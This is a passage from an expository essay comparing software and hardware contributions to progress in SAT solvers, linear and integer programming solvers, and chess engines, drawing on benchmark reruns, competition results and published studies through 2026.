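The comparison between hardware and software has two larger weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. Each solver ran on a single core with 512 MB of memory, which excludes two of the main hardware advances of the period, parallel processors and larger memories. This makes hardware look less useful than it was. The solvers also gave some wrong answers, which makes hardware look more useful relative to software. Fichte and colleagues did not check the answers, and Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus" for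 this reason. They point to a formula with no solution that zChaff declared solvable within a tenth of a second, before making any guesses. Grasp got the same formula wrong. On the new machine, Biere and colleagues found nine problems with conflicting answers, not counting those that only zChaff had solved, and they say that correcting the errors makes the new software look much better.

Their own reruns also cast doubt on Grasp's score. In the table above, Grasp is the best of the old solvers on the old machine, but it solved fewer problems than Chaff on all six of the museum's benchmark sets. The tie at 124 is probably too favourable to the old solvers, but there is no corrected total to show by how much.

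### Thirty years of winners on one machine

The SAT Museum compares competition winners from 1992 to 2022 and a few other influential solvers. Biere and colleagues ran them all on identical computers from 2016, allowing 5,000 seconds per problem, on the competition problems of 2002, 2011 and each year from 2019 to 2022. They also repaired the old code, because some programs had silently cut off long clauses and so solved a different formula. After the repairs, no two solvers disagreed on any problem.

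A later talk, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024), gives exact counts and adds benchmark sets. The table shows results for some of the solvers on a recent set and an old one.

| Solver | What it was known for | 2022 problems solved (of 400) | 2004 problems solved (of 324) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | backtracking search | 14 | 9 |
| Grasp (1997) | clause learning | 7 | 5 |
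| zChaff (2004) | watched literals, cheap branching | 32 | 113 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | preprocessing | 148 | 165 |
| MiniSat (2008) | preprocessing and search in one program | 190 | 210 |
| Glucose (2011) | better deletion of learned clauses | 191 | 246 |
| Lingeling (2014) | advanced inprocessing | 205 | 239 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | two search modes | 237 | 247 |
| MapleSat (2019) | removal of duplicate clauses | 245 | 255 |
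| Kissat (2020) | local search | 276 | 264 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | better choice of variables | 284 | 264 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | more aggressive local search | 281 | 263 |

Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. The winners from 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 of the problems from 2022. The 2019 winner solved 8 more, and Kissat, the 2020 winner, solved another 31 on top of that.

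Biere and colleagues had in mind a claim made in talks by two prominent researchers, Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. The museum shows that solvers improved a great deal over that period. On the problems from 2022, the 2005 winner solved 148 and the 2022 winner solved 281. It is harder to say whether that improvement includes a breakthrough. The total on the same problems had risen from 47 for Chaff in 2001 to 148 in 2005, and nothing since has matched that gain in relative terms. But the problems that remain unsolved are the hardest ones, so a smaller rise in the count does not prove that research has slowed.

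The causes of the jumps are also uncertain. Biere and colleagues associate the jump around 2005 with preprocessing, because SatELite-GTI combined a preprocessor with the solver MiniSat. But their later counts suggest most of the improvement came from MiniSat itself. On the problems from 2022, a 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 without the preprocessor, the combination solved 148, and BerkMin, a strong solver from 2003, solved 77. The preprocessor added only two solved problems on the 2004 set and none on the 2023 set.

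Biere and colleagues acknowledge a stake in the result, because they all enter solvers in the competition or help organize it. They also acknowledge that developers tune new solvers on past problems. The 2022 winner, a modified version of the 2021 winner, beat its predecessor on the 2021 problems, which its developers could study, but solved three fewer of the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen. A difference of three is too small to mean much, but the comparison suggests that tuning can account for a whole year's apparent gain.

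Tuning cannot explain the gains over longer periods. The 2021 winner solved 39 more of the unseen 2022 problems than the 2019 winner did. The same progress appears on the 2011 problems, which counts against the argument of another researcher, Laurent Simon, that organizers in recent years have selected problems that favour newer solvers. The newer solvers also keep a large lead on the 2004 problems, which are closer to what early developers had in mind. But the gain since 2011 is much smaller on those problems, partly because few unsolved ones remain.

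The gains carry over unevenly to other uses. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the SAT competition winners from 2016 to 2020 inside programs for MaxSAT, the task of satisfying as many clauses as possible when no assignment satisfies them all. Biere and colleagues report that the newer solvers beat MiniSat on only two families of problems. A MaxSAT program calls its SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas, so a likely reason is that lengthy simplification takes more time than it saves in each short call. But the newer solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin at finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, a task that also requires repeated calls. Developers who aim for competition scores can therefore produce large gains on competition problems and sometimes almost none elsewhere.

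### The competition winners since 2022

Scores from different years are not comparable, because the problems change every year and the computers sometimes do. The talk by Biere and colleagues compares solvers on the same problems and machines, including the 2023 winner and a new version of Kissat. They previewed that version in May 2024, three months before it won that year's competition. The table adds the comparisons for 2025. Each set has 400 problems.

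| Newer solver | Older solver | Problems | Newer solved | Older solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 winner | 2022 winner | 2023 | 285 | 232 |
| 2023 winner | 2022 winner | 2022 | 272 | 281 |
| Kissat preview (2024) | 2023 winner | 2023 | 290 | 285 |
| Kissat preview (2024) | 2023 winner | 2022 | 301 | 272 |
| 2025 winner | 2024 winner | 2025, with proofs | 327 | 321 |
| 2025 winner | 2024 winner | 2025, without proofs | 340 | 334 |

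The 2023 winner solved 53 more problems than the 2022 winner or 9 fewer, depending on which year's problems are used. It added a preprocessing step to CaDiCaL called bounded variable addition, which shortens a formula by introducing a new variable. If a formula contains a clause for every pairing of 100 conditions with 100 others, the solver can replace those 10,000 clauses with 200 by linking each condition to the new variable. This helps greatly on some formulas and not at all on others. The competition asks participants to submit problems, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams sent in problems that suited this kind of technique. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL, which lacks the new step, solved 24 more of the 2023 problems than the 2022 winner did, so almost half of the apparent one-year gain was already available in a four-year-old program.

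Kissat's gain in 2024 was more consistent, since the preview version beat the 2023 winner on both sets. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kissat solved 306 problems in the competition itself and the runner-up solved 290. Kissat's developers had added several inprocessing methods. One of them recognizes descriptions of logic gates, the elements of a digital circuit. When two gates of the same kind have the same inputs, their outputs must be equal, so the method merges the variables for those outputs.

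*CaDiCaL 3.0* (Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) describes the transfer of these methods to CaDiCaL, which has features that Kissat lacks, such as support for repeated calls. The new version solved 326 of the 2025 problems, compared with 307 for the old one on the same machines. Even though the ideas were known and the solvers closely related, the transfer took substantial programming work. The additions, including the code for producing proofs, increased the program from 46,000 to 64,000 lines.

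The 2025 competition provided a good comparison because Biere, Faller and colleagues submitted essentially the same Kissat that had won the year before, as they explain in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* (2025). *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved six more problems than Kissat. It solved ten more of the formulas that have a solution and four fewer of those that have none. The official ranking uses average running time, counting each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds, and by that measure AE-Kissat-MAB improved on Kissat by about 6.5 percent. Pollitt and colleagues reran both solvers without requiring them to produce proofs and again found a difference of six problems.

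No rerun of the previous winner has been published for 2026. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, gives the new winner's total as 276. That is lower than the 2025 winner's 327, but both the problems and the computers were new. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives the planned number of problems only as between 300 and 600.

The 2026 winner combined Kissat with satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetry. If a formula describes ten identical trucks, one failed plan can reappear in up to 3.6 million versions that differ only in which truck does what. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that rule out most of these duplicates. Older tools often added so many clauses that the formula became unwieldy. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) describes a method that adds only clauses with one or two conditions. These simplify the formula and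 may expose new symmetries, which the tool can break in another round. Compared with CaDiCaL alone, CaDiCaL with this method improved the score used for the official ranking by 22 percent on the 2025 problems and by 12 percent on a large collection from earlier years. That is more than the 2025 winner's whole gain. But CaDiCaL is weaker than the leading versions of Kissat, so the gain over the previous winner may have been smaller.

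A gain of six problems in a year is small, but extra hardware does not add many problems either. SAtRes reports that the best solver in the 2026 parallel track solved 300 problems, using 32 cores for up to 1,000 seconds per problem. The single-core winner, which had 5,000 seconds per problem, solved 276. The parallel solver therefore solved 24 more problems with 6.4 times as much core time. With 800 cores and 200 seconds, or 32 times the single-core winner's core time, the total was 301. The comparison is rough because parallel searches duplicate some work and the tracks ran under different rules, but in this range a few more solved problems can be worth a substantial increase in computing power.

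StarExec, the shared cluster that hosted the competition until 2024, gives an idea of how much compute these researchers had for experiments. It had more than 275 computers and served 16 research communities. Heule and colleagues put its load at between 500,000 and several million solver runs a week. Each run was small enough for one computer, so researchers could test an idea at full scale on hundreds of problems without a larger machine than the solvers' users had.

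## Linear and integer programming: old and new solvers compared

The most quoted figure for software progress comes from linear programming. One production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and LP software of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Science advisers to the US president published these numbers in 2010 and credited them to Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin.

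The algorithmic part comes from a test by Robert Bixby, who created the commercial solver CPLEX and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes the test, which used a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a PC with a Pentium 4 processor, and it finished after 29.8 days. On the same kind of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for slower hardware gives 82 years. Bixby measured the software speed-up, but the 82 years is an extrapolation to machines that may not have had enough memory to hold the model.

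The model is also unrepresentative of the field. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that from 1988 to 2004, LP algorithms improved 3,300-fold on average over a whole test set, while machines improved 1,600-fold. The famous model's gain from algorithms was 13 times this average, probably in part because the model is large. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier test by Bixby in which 677 models gained a factor of 2.3 on average between 1997 and 2001, while those with more than 500,000 constraints gained a factor of over 20.

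Even the factor of 3,300 slightly overstates the newer software's advantage. *Future perspectives of optimization* (Grötschel, 2014) reproduces Bixby's table, which compares one old algorithm with the fastest of three newer ones on each model. A user gets the full speedup only by running all three or correctly guessing which will be fastest.

### How the solvers work

Suppose a workshop earns $50 on a shelf and $40 on a stool. A shelf takes 6 hours of labour and 1 board, a stool takes 4 hours and 2 boards, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 boards. With x shelves and y stools, the problem is to

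maximize 50x + 40y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with x and y at least 0.

If fractions are acceptable, this is a linear program. The feasible plans form a polygon with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3), and at least one corner is optimal. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Here it starts at (0, 0) with $0, moves to (4, 0) for $200 and then to (3, 1.5) for $210, where it stops because both neighbouring corners give less profit.

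Interior-point methods instead move through the middle of the region. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, but a few dozen steps are usually enough. Koch and colleagues describe a model with 29 million variables that took 139 days in 2009. Each step took 56 hours, which implies about 60 steps.

In the mid-1980s many specialists thought that LP software had little left to gain. Then Narendra Karmarkar published the first practical interior-point method with a good worst-case guarantee, and the competition revived work on simplex as well. Most constraints involve only a few variables, so nearly all the coefficients are zero, and programmers learned to exploit this. They also developed the dual simplex method into a general-purpose algorithm. It starts from a solution that is better than any feasible one and repairs the violated constraints one at a time. It can therefore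 quickly re-solve a problem with an added constraint, which integer programming requires constantly.

The workshop cannot sell half a stool, so its real problem is a MILP. Branch and bound first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement, which gives an upper limit of $210 on the profit. It then splits the problem into plans with at most one stool, where the limit is $206.67, and plans with at least two, where it is $180. If the solver has already found the plan of four shelves for $200, it can discard both cases, because profits come in multiples of $10 and neither case can reach $210. Solvers use heuristics, quick methods that come with no guarantee, to find good plans early.

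A cutting plane can make the split unnecessary. Halving the labour constraint gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12, and adding the board constraint gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, x + y can be at most 4. This constraint rules out the fractional plan without ruling out any whole-number plan, and the best remaining corner is (4, 0), the true optimum.

Without presolve, the simplification step before the search, some searches never end. Bixby gives the example of maximizing x + y when 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and both variables may be any whole numbers, including negative ones. Branch and bound alone never finishes, because after every split the solver can raise one variable and lower the other, which keeps the upper bound on x + y at one half. Presolve divides the constraint by two and rounds down to x + y ≤ 0, so the maximum is 0. A customer's model with only 51 variables had the same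 flaw, and a solver had examined 32 million cases in 1.4 days without any progress.

### A backlog of ideas

In 2007 Bixby recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, and ran them on identical machines with almost 1,900 MILP models from industry and research. The largest speedup between versions, more than tenfold, came with version 6.5 in 1998. Bixby attributes it to some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had hardly used. In the 1980s, research teams had modified commercial solvers and shown that cutting planes and presolve could solve models that otherwise looked intractable, but the vendors kept the basic method of the 1970s. The CPLEX team then set out to implement as many of the neglected ideas as possible, including Ralph Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, which dated from 1960. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao et al.,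 2026) reports a later test that switched off one kind of cutting plane at a time. Performance fell most without Gomory's cuts, the oldest kind.

This is the clearest case in the optimization record of a large gain that needed programming effort rather than a new machine. More research labour could presumably have produced it years earlier, but a backlog like this can be used up only once.

The total gain is harder to state. For each pair of consecutive versions, Bixby averaged the speed-up over the models that at least one of them solved. Multiplying these averages gives a total speed-up of 29,530 times. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these versions directly and found an average speed-up of only 67.9 times. The time limit of 30,000 seconds accounts for much of the difference, since the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the models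 in that time. An invented example with two models shows how.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy model | 3,000 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Hard model | unfinished | unfinished | 3,000 s |

The averages are geometric means, so factors of 10 and 1,000 average to 100. Between versions 1 and 2, only the easy model counts, with a factor of 100. Between versions 2 and 3, the easy model is solved no faster and the hard one at least 10 times faster. Using 10 gives an average of 3.2, and multiplying the two steps gives 316. Comparing version 3 directly with version 1 gives factors of 100 and 10, which average to 32. The true average depends on how long version 1 would have needed for the hard model. It is 100 if that time is 300,000 seconds and 1,000 if it is 30 million seconds. The direct figure of 32 is therefore a lower limit, but the chained figure of 316 can be too high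 or too low.

Bixby later multiplied the chained figure by 43, Gurobi's own measurement of its speedup from version 1.0 to 7.0, and got a total speedup of 1.3 million since 1991. Bixby also estimated that current software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine. No one ran that comparison, and the estimate assumes that the software speedup would be just as large on the old machine. In SAT solving, Fichte and colleagues found that better software helped more on the new machine.

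### Twenty years on one machine

The most careful comparison is by Koch and colleagues, who tested solvers from around 2001 against those of around 2020. (Xpress changed its numbering scheme in between.)

| Solver | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX | 7.0 (2000) | 12.10 (2019) |
| Xpress | 14.10 (2002) | 8.11 (2020) |
| MOSEK, for LP only | 3.2 (2003) | 8.1 (2017) |
| Gurobi | none | 9.0 (2020) |
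| COPT, for LP only | none | 1.4 (2020) |

The comparison used the fastest old solver and the fastest new one on each problem, to measure the progress of the field rather than of one company. This matters because solvers with the same average speed can differ a thousandfold on a single problem. All these runs used a PC with an eight-core Intel i7 processor and 64 GB of memory.

The team measured the speedup from hardware separately by running unchanged code on that PC and on an 870 MHz Pentium III from around 2001. An interior-point code was 21 times faster on average on the newer machine, with a range of 16 to 47 over 33 problems. A simplex code for network problems was 20 times faster, but only about ten times faster when the other cores were busy. The new solvers could not run on the old computer, so the study lacks one of the four solver-and-hardware combinations that the SAT time-leap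 test had.

The LP problems came mostly from public benchmarks, with three models from energy research. The MILP problems came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, the standard public collection. The team dropped problems that were too quick to time and MILP problems that no new solver could finish in six hours. The old solvers had 24 hours. Both generations solved 56 of the 60 LP problems and 105 of the 339 MILP problems. On these, the new software was about 9 times faster for LP and about 50 times faster for MILP. Including faster hardware, the total speedups were about 180-fold for LP and 1,000-fold for MILP.

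Over twenty years, a 9-fold speedup is a doubling every 6.3 years, and a 50-fold speedup is a doubling every 3.5 years. Hardware became 20 times faster, which is a doubling every 4.6 years. The software factors include some hardware progress, because the new solvers could use up to eight threads, while most of the old code could use only one.

The speedups also vary enormously between problems. A new solver on the PC solved one MILP problem 33 times faster than an old solver on the Pentium III, and another 43,725 times faster.

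### Problems without a ratio

The factor of 50 leaves out the most important gain. Of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, 149 remained unsolved after each old solver had run for a full day on the modern PC. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these problems. No one knows how long the old solvers would have needed, so these problems have no known speed-up factor.

Analysts often record an unfinished run as taking the time limit, or a multiple of it as a penalty. Koch and colleagues show that changing this value can produce almost any result on the same problems.

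| Time limit | Unfinished run counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

They therefore prefer to report the factor of 50 and the 62 percent of newly solvable problems side by side. The factor of 335 is still useful as a lower limit on the average gain for this collection, and it means a doubling time of at most 2.4 years.

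However, the collection favours the new solvers. In a talk about the study, Koch and colleagues say that, among other conditions, a problem could enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark only if some solver of the day could finish it within four hours, so problems that remain out of reach do not count against the new software. Five problems from the 2003 edition were still unsolved in 2022, despite attempts on supercomputers. Developers had also tuned their newer versions on MIPLIB for years.

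More computing time would have helped the old solvers little. Only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, so twelve times as much computation let them solve 14 more, while better software added 149 in MIPLIB 2017 alone. Effective compute treats better software as a multiple of the hardware, which doesn't fit these results, because a solver that was uniformly twelve times faster would also have gained only those 14 problems. The improvement came largely from avoiding the search, since the new solvers finished 25 problems without any branching and the old ones finished 2.

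Extra cores mainly let a solver examine more cases at once, so they help less when better algorithms leave fewer cases to examine. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithmic progress no longer reinforce each other as they once did.

The table collects the main estimates. They use different problems and methods, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Software measured | Period | Speed-up factor | Years per doubling |
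|---|---|---|---|
| LP, the production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 1.0 |
| LP, Bixby's average | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.4 |
| LP, Koch and colleagues | about 2001–2020 | 9 | 6.3 |
| MILP, Bixby's chained average | 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 1.1 |
| MILP, Lodi's direct average | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 2.6 |
| MILP, problems both generations solved | about 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 |
| MILP, unfinished runs counted as 24 hours | about 2001–2020 | at least 335 | at most 2.4 |

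The slowdown in LP is too large for differences in method to explain. The slowdown in MILP is uncertain because the early estimates vary so much.

### Vendors' figures and public benchmarks

Vendors publish more recent numbers. Gurobi advertises a 91-fold speed-up on MILP since its version 1.1, tested on one type of four-core machine. The company used its own collection of models, included only those in a bracket of running times above 100 seconds, and counted each unfinished run as ten times the time limit. All three choices tend to raise the factor. Gurobi also reports a 45-fold speed-up on LP since version 9.0. That would be a remarkable recovery, but the notes beside the figure describe settings for versions 1 to 4, so the starting version may be a misprint.

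Independent figures for the leading commercial solvers have become scarce. Mittelmann (2019) explains why in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk extended in March 2026. At a 2018 conference, Gurobi claimed to be 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress, citing 99 problems from a benchmark that is valid only as a full set of 240. Gurobi apologized, but the owners of CPLEX and Xpress asked Hans Mittelmann, who runs the best-known public benchmarks, to remove their results, and Gurobi's were removed too. Gurobi's results reappear in the tables for 2023, when it solved 227 of the 240 problems within two hours each. The 2026 results include none of the three solvers, and the Chinese solver COPT solved the most problems, 219. The public record therefore cannot show how far the best MILP software has advanced since 2023.

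Tuning to known problems makes the remaining results harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues note that developers brought even an old version of CPLEX to the top of public benchmarks only by adjusting its settings to them. Mittelmann guards against this by keeping 16 of 65 LP problems secret and by shuffling the rows and columns of MIPLIB problems, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. After a new shuffle, four of the five entries he reran were 9 to 24 percent faster, while Huawei's OptVerse slowed from 117 to 173 seconds. Tuning to the earlier shuffle would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove tuning, because the solver versions may also have changed.

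### Linear programming on graphics processors

Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, and repeated the point in 2017. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured is consistent with this because their comparison starts around 2001 and includes better presolve and parallel code. About 2 percent of practical MILP models were held up because their linear programs were too hard to solve. For one scheduling model, the first linear program took 18 hours and the full run took 92 days.

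Hardware was part of the trouble, because single cores were no longer getting much faster and the simplex method is hard to split across many cores. GPUs offered thousands of cores, but according to Koch and colleagues, no leading LP or MILP solver used them as late as 2020, because GPUs work best on dense blocks of numbers and these solvers depend on equations whose coefficients are mostly zero.

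The way out was an algorithm that solves no equations. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, describe solvers built on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). In the workshop example, the method keeps a production plan x and a price y for each scarce resource, and it repeats two updates:

x_new = max(0, x + τ(c − Aᵀy))

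y_new = max(0, y + σ(A(2x_new − x) − b))

The vector c lists the profits, A the resources each product needs, and b the supplies, while τ and σ set the step sizes. Each round increases the planned output of any product that earns more than its resources cost at current prices, and raises the price of any resource the plan needs more of than the workshop has. The prices settle at $7.50 for an hour of labour and $5 for a board, so the resources cost exactly $50 for a shelf and $40 for a stool. The method may need many thousands of rounds, but each round only multiplies A by a list of numbers, which a GPU can spread over its cores.

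Mittelmann compared such solvers with conventional ones on the 65 LP problems. The solvers had to find a nearly optimal solution, not an exact corner of the feasible region. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU for data centres, and the ordinary processor is an Intel chip.

| Solver | Hardware | Average time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | ordinary processor | 25.3 s | 65 |
| PDLP (based on PDHG) | ordinary processor | 421 s | 50 |
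| cuPDLP (based on PDHG) | H100 | 47.1 s | 56 |
| cuPDLPx (based on PDHG) | H100 | 41.1 s | 61 |
| COPT, GPU version | H100 | 21.2 s | 64 |

On an ordinary processor, PDLP took 17 times as long as COPT and solved fewer problems, so a fixed-hardware comparison on that machine would have shown the new approach to be a step backwards. On the H100 it becomes competitive, and on Nvidia's newer B200 the GPU version of COPT needs only 15.1 seconds. This software progress depended on newer hardware, though it came years after GPUs were common. Researchers could still make discoveries of this kind with today's chips, but a researcher confined to the processors of 2001 would have had no reason to pursue this one.

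The new solvers are also improving quickly. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report that their solver, cuPDLPx, is 7.1 to 8.4 times faster than an earlier GPU solver, cuPDLP.jl, on linear programs from MIPLIB, and 9.9 to 11.5 times faster on Mittelmann's LP problems. That would match two decades of progress on ordinary processors. But these are the developers' own figures, and Mittelmann's table shows a much smaller lead over cuPDLP. The talk lists version 0.2.5 of cuPDLPx for the B200 tests, while the developers' figures are for version 0.4.0, and the cuPDLP in the table may be a faster rewrite of the original.

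The advantage of GPUs is clearest on very large problems. On a B200 GPU, at least one of four solvers finished 11 of 12 linear programs with between 6 million and 250 million variables, and one of the largest took 41 minutes. GPU solvers' answers are usually less precise than those of conventional solvers, which matters when a MILP solver has to use them.

Integer programming has gained much less from GPUs, because each subproblem in the search tree requires a different computation and GPU cores work best when they all perform the same operation at once. In a test on 233 MIPLIB problems, Nvidia's cuOpt on an H100 found feasible solutions for 225 but proved only 57 optimal. HiGHS, a free solver running on an ordinary processor, found feasible solutions for 212 and proved 97 optimal. A composite of commercial solvers found feasible solutions for 227 and proved 180 optimal.

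## Chess engines: old and new programs on old and new hardware

Chess engines, like MILP solvers, face a tree of cases far too large to search in full, so much of the progress has come from finding parts to skip. Progress is easier to measure in chess because two engines can play each other. An experimenter can give the older engine more computing time until the match is even, and the ratio of the two times is the speed-up factor.

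### How an engine chooses a move

A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, leads to 35⁶ or 1.8 billion positions. A basic engine scores each of them with an evaluation function, which adds up the pieces and adjusts for things like an exposed king. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer by examining far fewer positions. Suppose the engine has established that move A keeps the game level at worst, and then finds a reply to move B that wins the engine's queen. It can reject B without examining the opponent's other replies, because B is already worse than A. If the engine always examined the best moves first, it would need only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion positions, and each further move ahead would multiply the work by about 6, the square root of 35. In practice,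 engines estimate fairly well which moves are best, using quick shallow searches and a hash table that stores results for positions they have already met.

Engines also prune moves that merely look bad. They search such a move to a lower depth and return to it only if the shallow search shows it is better than expected. This can miss a good move, but it saves a great deal of work. In *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Dann Corbit estimates that each extra move of depth multiplied the work by about 6 in the 1980s and multiplies it by 2 or less today. Looking ten moves ahead requires searching about 60 million positions at a factor of 6 and about a thousand at a factor of 2.

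*Useful data*, a page of measurements by the developers of the free engine Stockfish, gives more recent counts. From the starting position, Stockfish 9 (2018) searched 208 million positions to reach a depth of 30, and Stockfish 17 (2024) searched 6.3 million. The newer version skips more at every level, so its search to depth 30 is less thorough and the 33-fold drop in positions is not a 33-fold speed-up.

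The largest recent change was in the evaluation. In 2020 Stockfish adopted NNUE, a small neural network from computer shogi that runs on an ordinary processor. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine updates the first layer's previous results instead of recomputing them. When the developers switched this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the engine ran 46 percent slower and lost 68 Elo points. Even with the shortcut, that version searched about 1.3 million positions a second, while the last version without a network searched 2.3 million on the same model of processor. The better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines on one type of processor, puts the first version with NNUE 168 points above its predecessor in very fast games and 90 points above it in slower ones.

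### A modern engine at the speed of old machines

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well a modern engine would have played on older computers. A hardware overhang exists when existing machines could do much more with better software. Hippke ran thousands of games on a modern machine using Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with no neural network, and capped the number of positions it could search to simulate slower processors. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each cap to a processor speed and each speed to a year.

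By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have been rated about 3,000 on a desktop computer from 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov using 480 special-purpose chess chips. It would have matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 on a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994. Hippke put the largest gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines of earlier years at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The gap was smaller at the speed of 1980s machines, where no program could search much.

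Hippke repeated the work with fuller documentation in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). A public rating list rated Stockfish 8 at 3,302 at about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke matched the engine against a copy with half the thinking time, then that copy against another with half the time of the previous one, and continued for twelve halvings.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving |
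|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

Hippke measured these losses in real games, though the individual steps are noisy. The dates are extrapolated, this time from Stockfish benchmarks on old PCs instead of general processor speeds. The estimated year in which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. PC engines of the time reached that level around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years. Hippke warned that the link between search speed and year could be off by a factor of a few for the older machines. The comparison with Kasparov is even rougher, because his rating came from games against people and Stockfish's came from games against other engines.

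A little evidence also comes from actual old hardware. In *The future of computer chess*, another TalkChess thread, Uri Blass quotes the Swedish rating list for two engines on the same 450 MHz processor. Rybka 1 Beta, from 2005, was rated 2,774, and the older Genius 6.5 was rated 2,481. Rybka's rating was based on only 115 games and had a margin of error of about 64 points either way, but its 293-point lead is well outside that margin.

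Kai Laskos, who started the thread in which Corbit posted, estimated that Stockfish 8 could have searched about 600,000 positions per move on the processor in Mephisto Roma, a chess computer from 1987, enough for a human-scale rating above 2,800. The machine's own program rated about 2,070. Nobody ran Stockfish 8 on that machine. Laskos based the speed on memory of a Stockfish version for the Commodore Amiga, but later could not find that version.

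### An old engine on a new machine

The reverse test was harder to arrange. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first chose Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but reports that versions from before 2001 cannot communicate with today's testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, a 1994 engine that its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish.

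When one engine wins every game, the result doesn't show how large the gap in strength is. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,544 on a modern machine. At that difference, Rebel would draw about one game in 2,200. Hippke calculated that collecting ten draws would take about 15 days, and did not continue the test.

Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021, were close enough to compare, and the older version needed about 32 times as much thinking time to match the newer one. Over the same years, a good home processor became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. Software progress was therefore equivalent to about five doublings of speed, compared with about three from hardware.

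Hippke instead measured the contributions of hardware and software in Elo points. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the thinking time closed 189 points of the gap, which was 379 points on a list covering many engines and 631 in Stockfish's tests against itself. Hardware therefore accounted for between 30 and 50 percent, well below the share implied by Thompson and colleagues' regression. Laskos found a similar split over a longer period, 1987 to 2017, with about 1,250 points from software and 620 from faster single cores. Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and it is an assumption that the result also holds for longer games.

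### General improvement or adaptation to bigger computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed paired matches to separate general improvements from those that help only on bigger computers. The matches would give one speed-up factor at the old hardware's speed and another at the new hardware's. A large research effort with frozen hardware could expect further general improvements, but not gains from adapting to bigger computers.

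Hippke's tests do not give both figures for any one pair of engines, but Stockfish's developers have come closer by playing Stockfish 14 (2021) against Stockfish 17 (2024) at two time controls. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to match it. When Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 still trailed with eight times as much, and the developers estimate that it would need sixteen times as much. The speed-up factor therefore rose from about 6 to an estimated 16 when the base time was six times as long.

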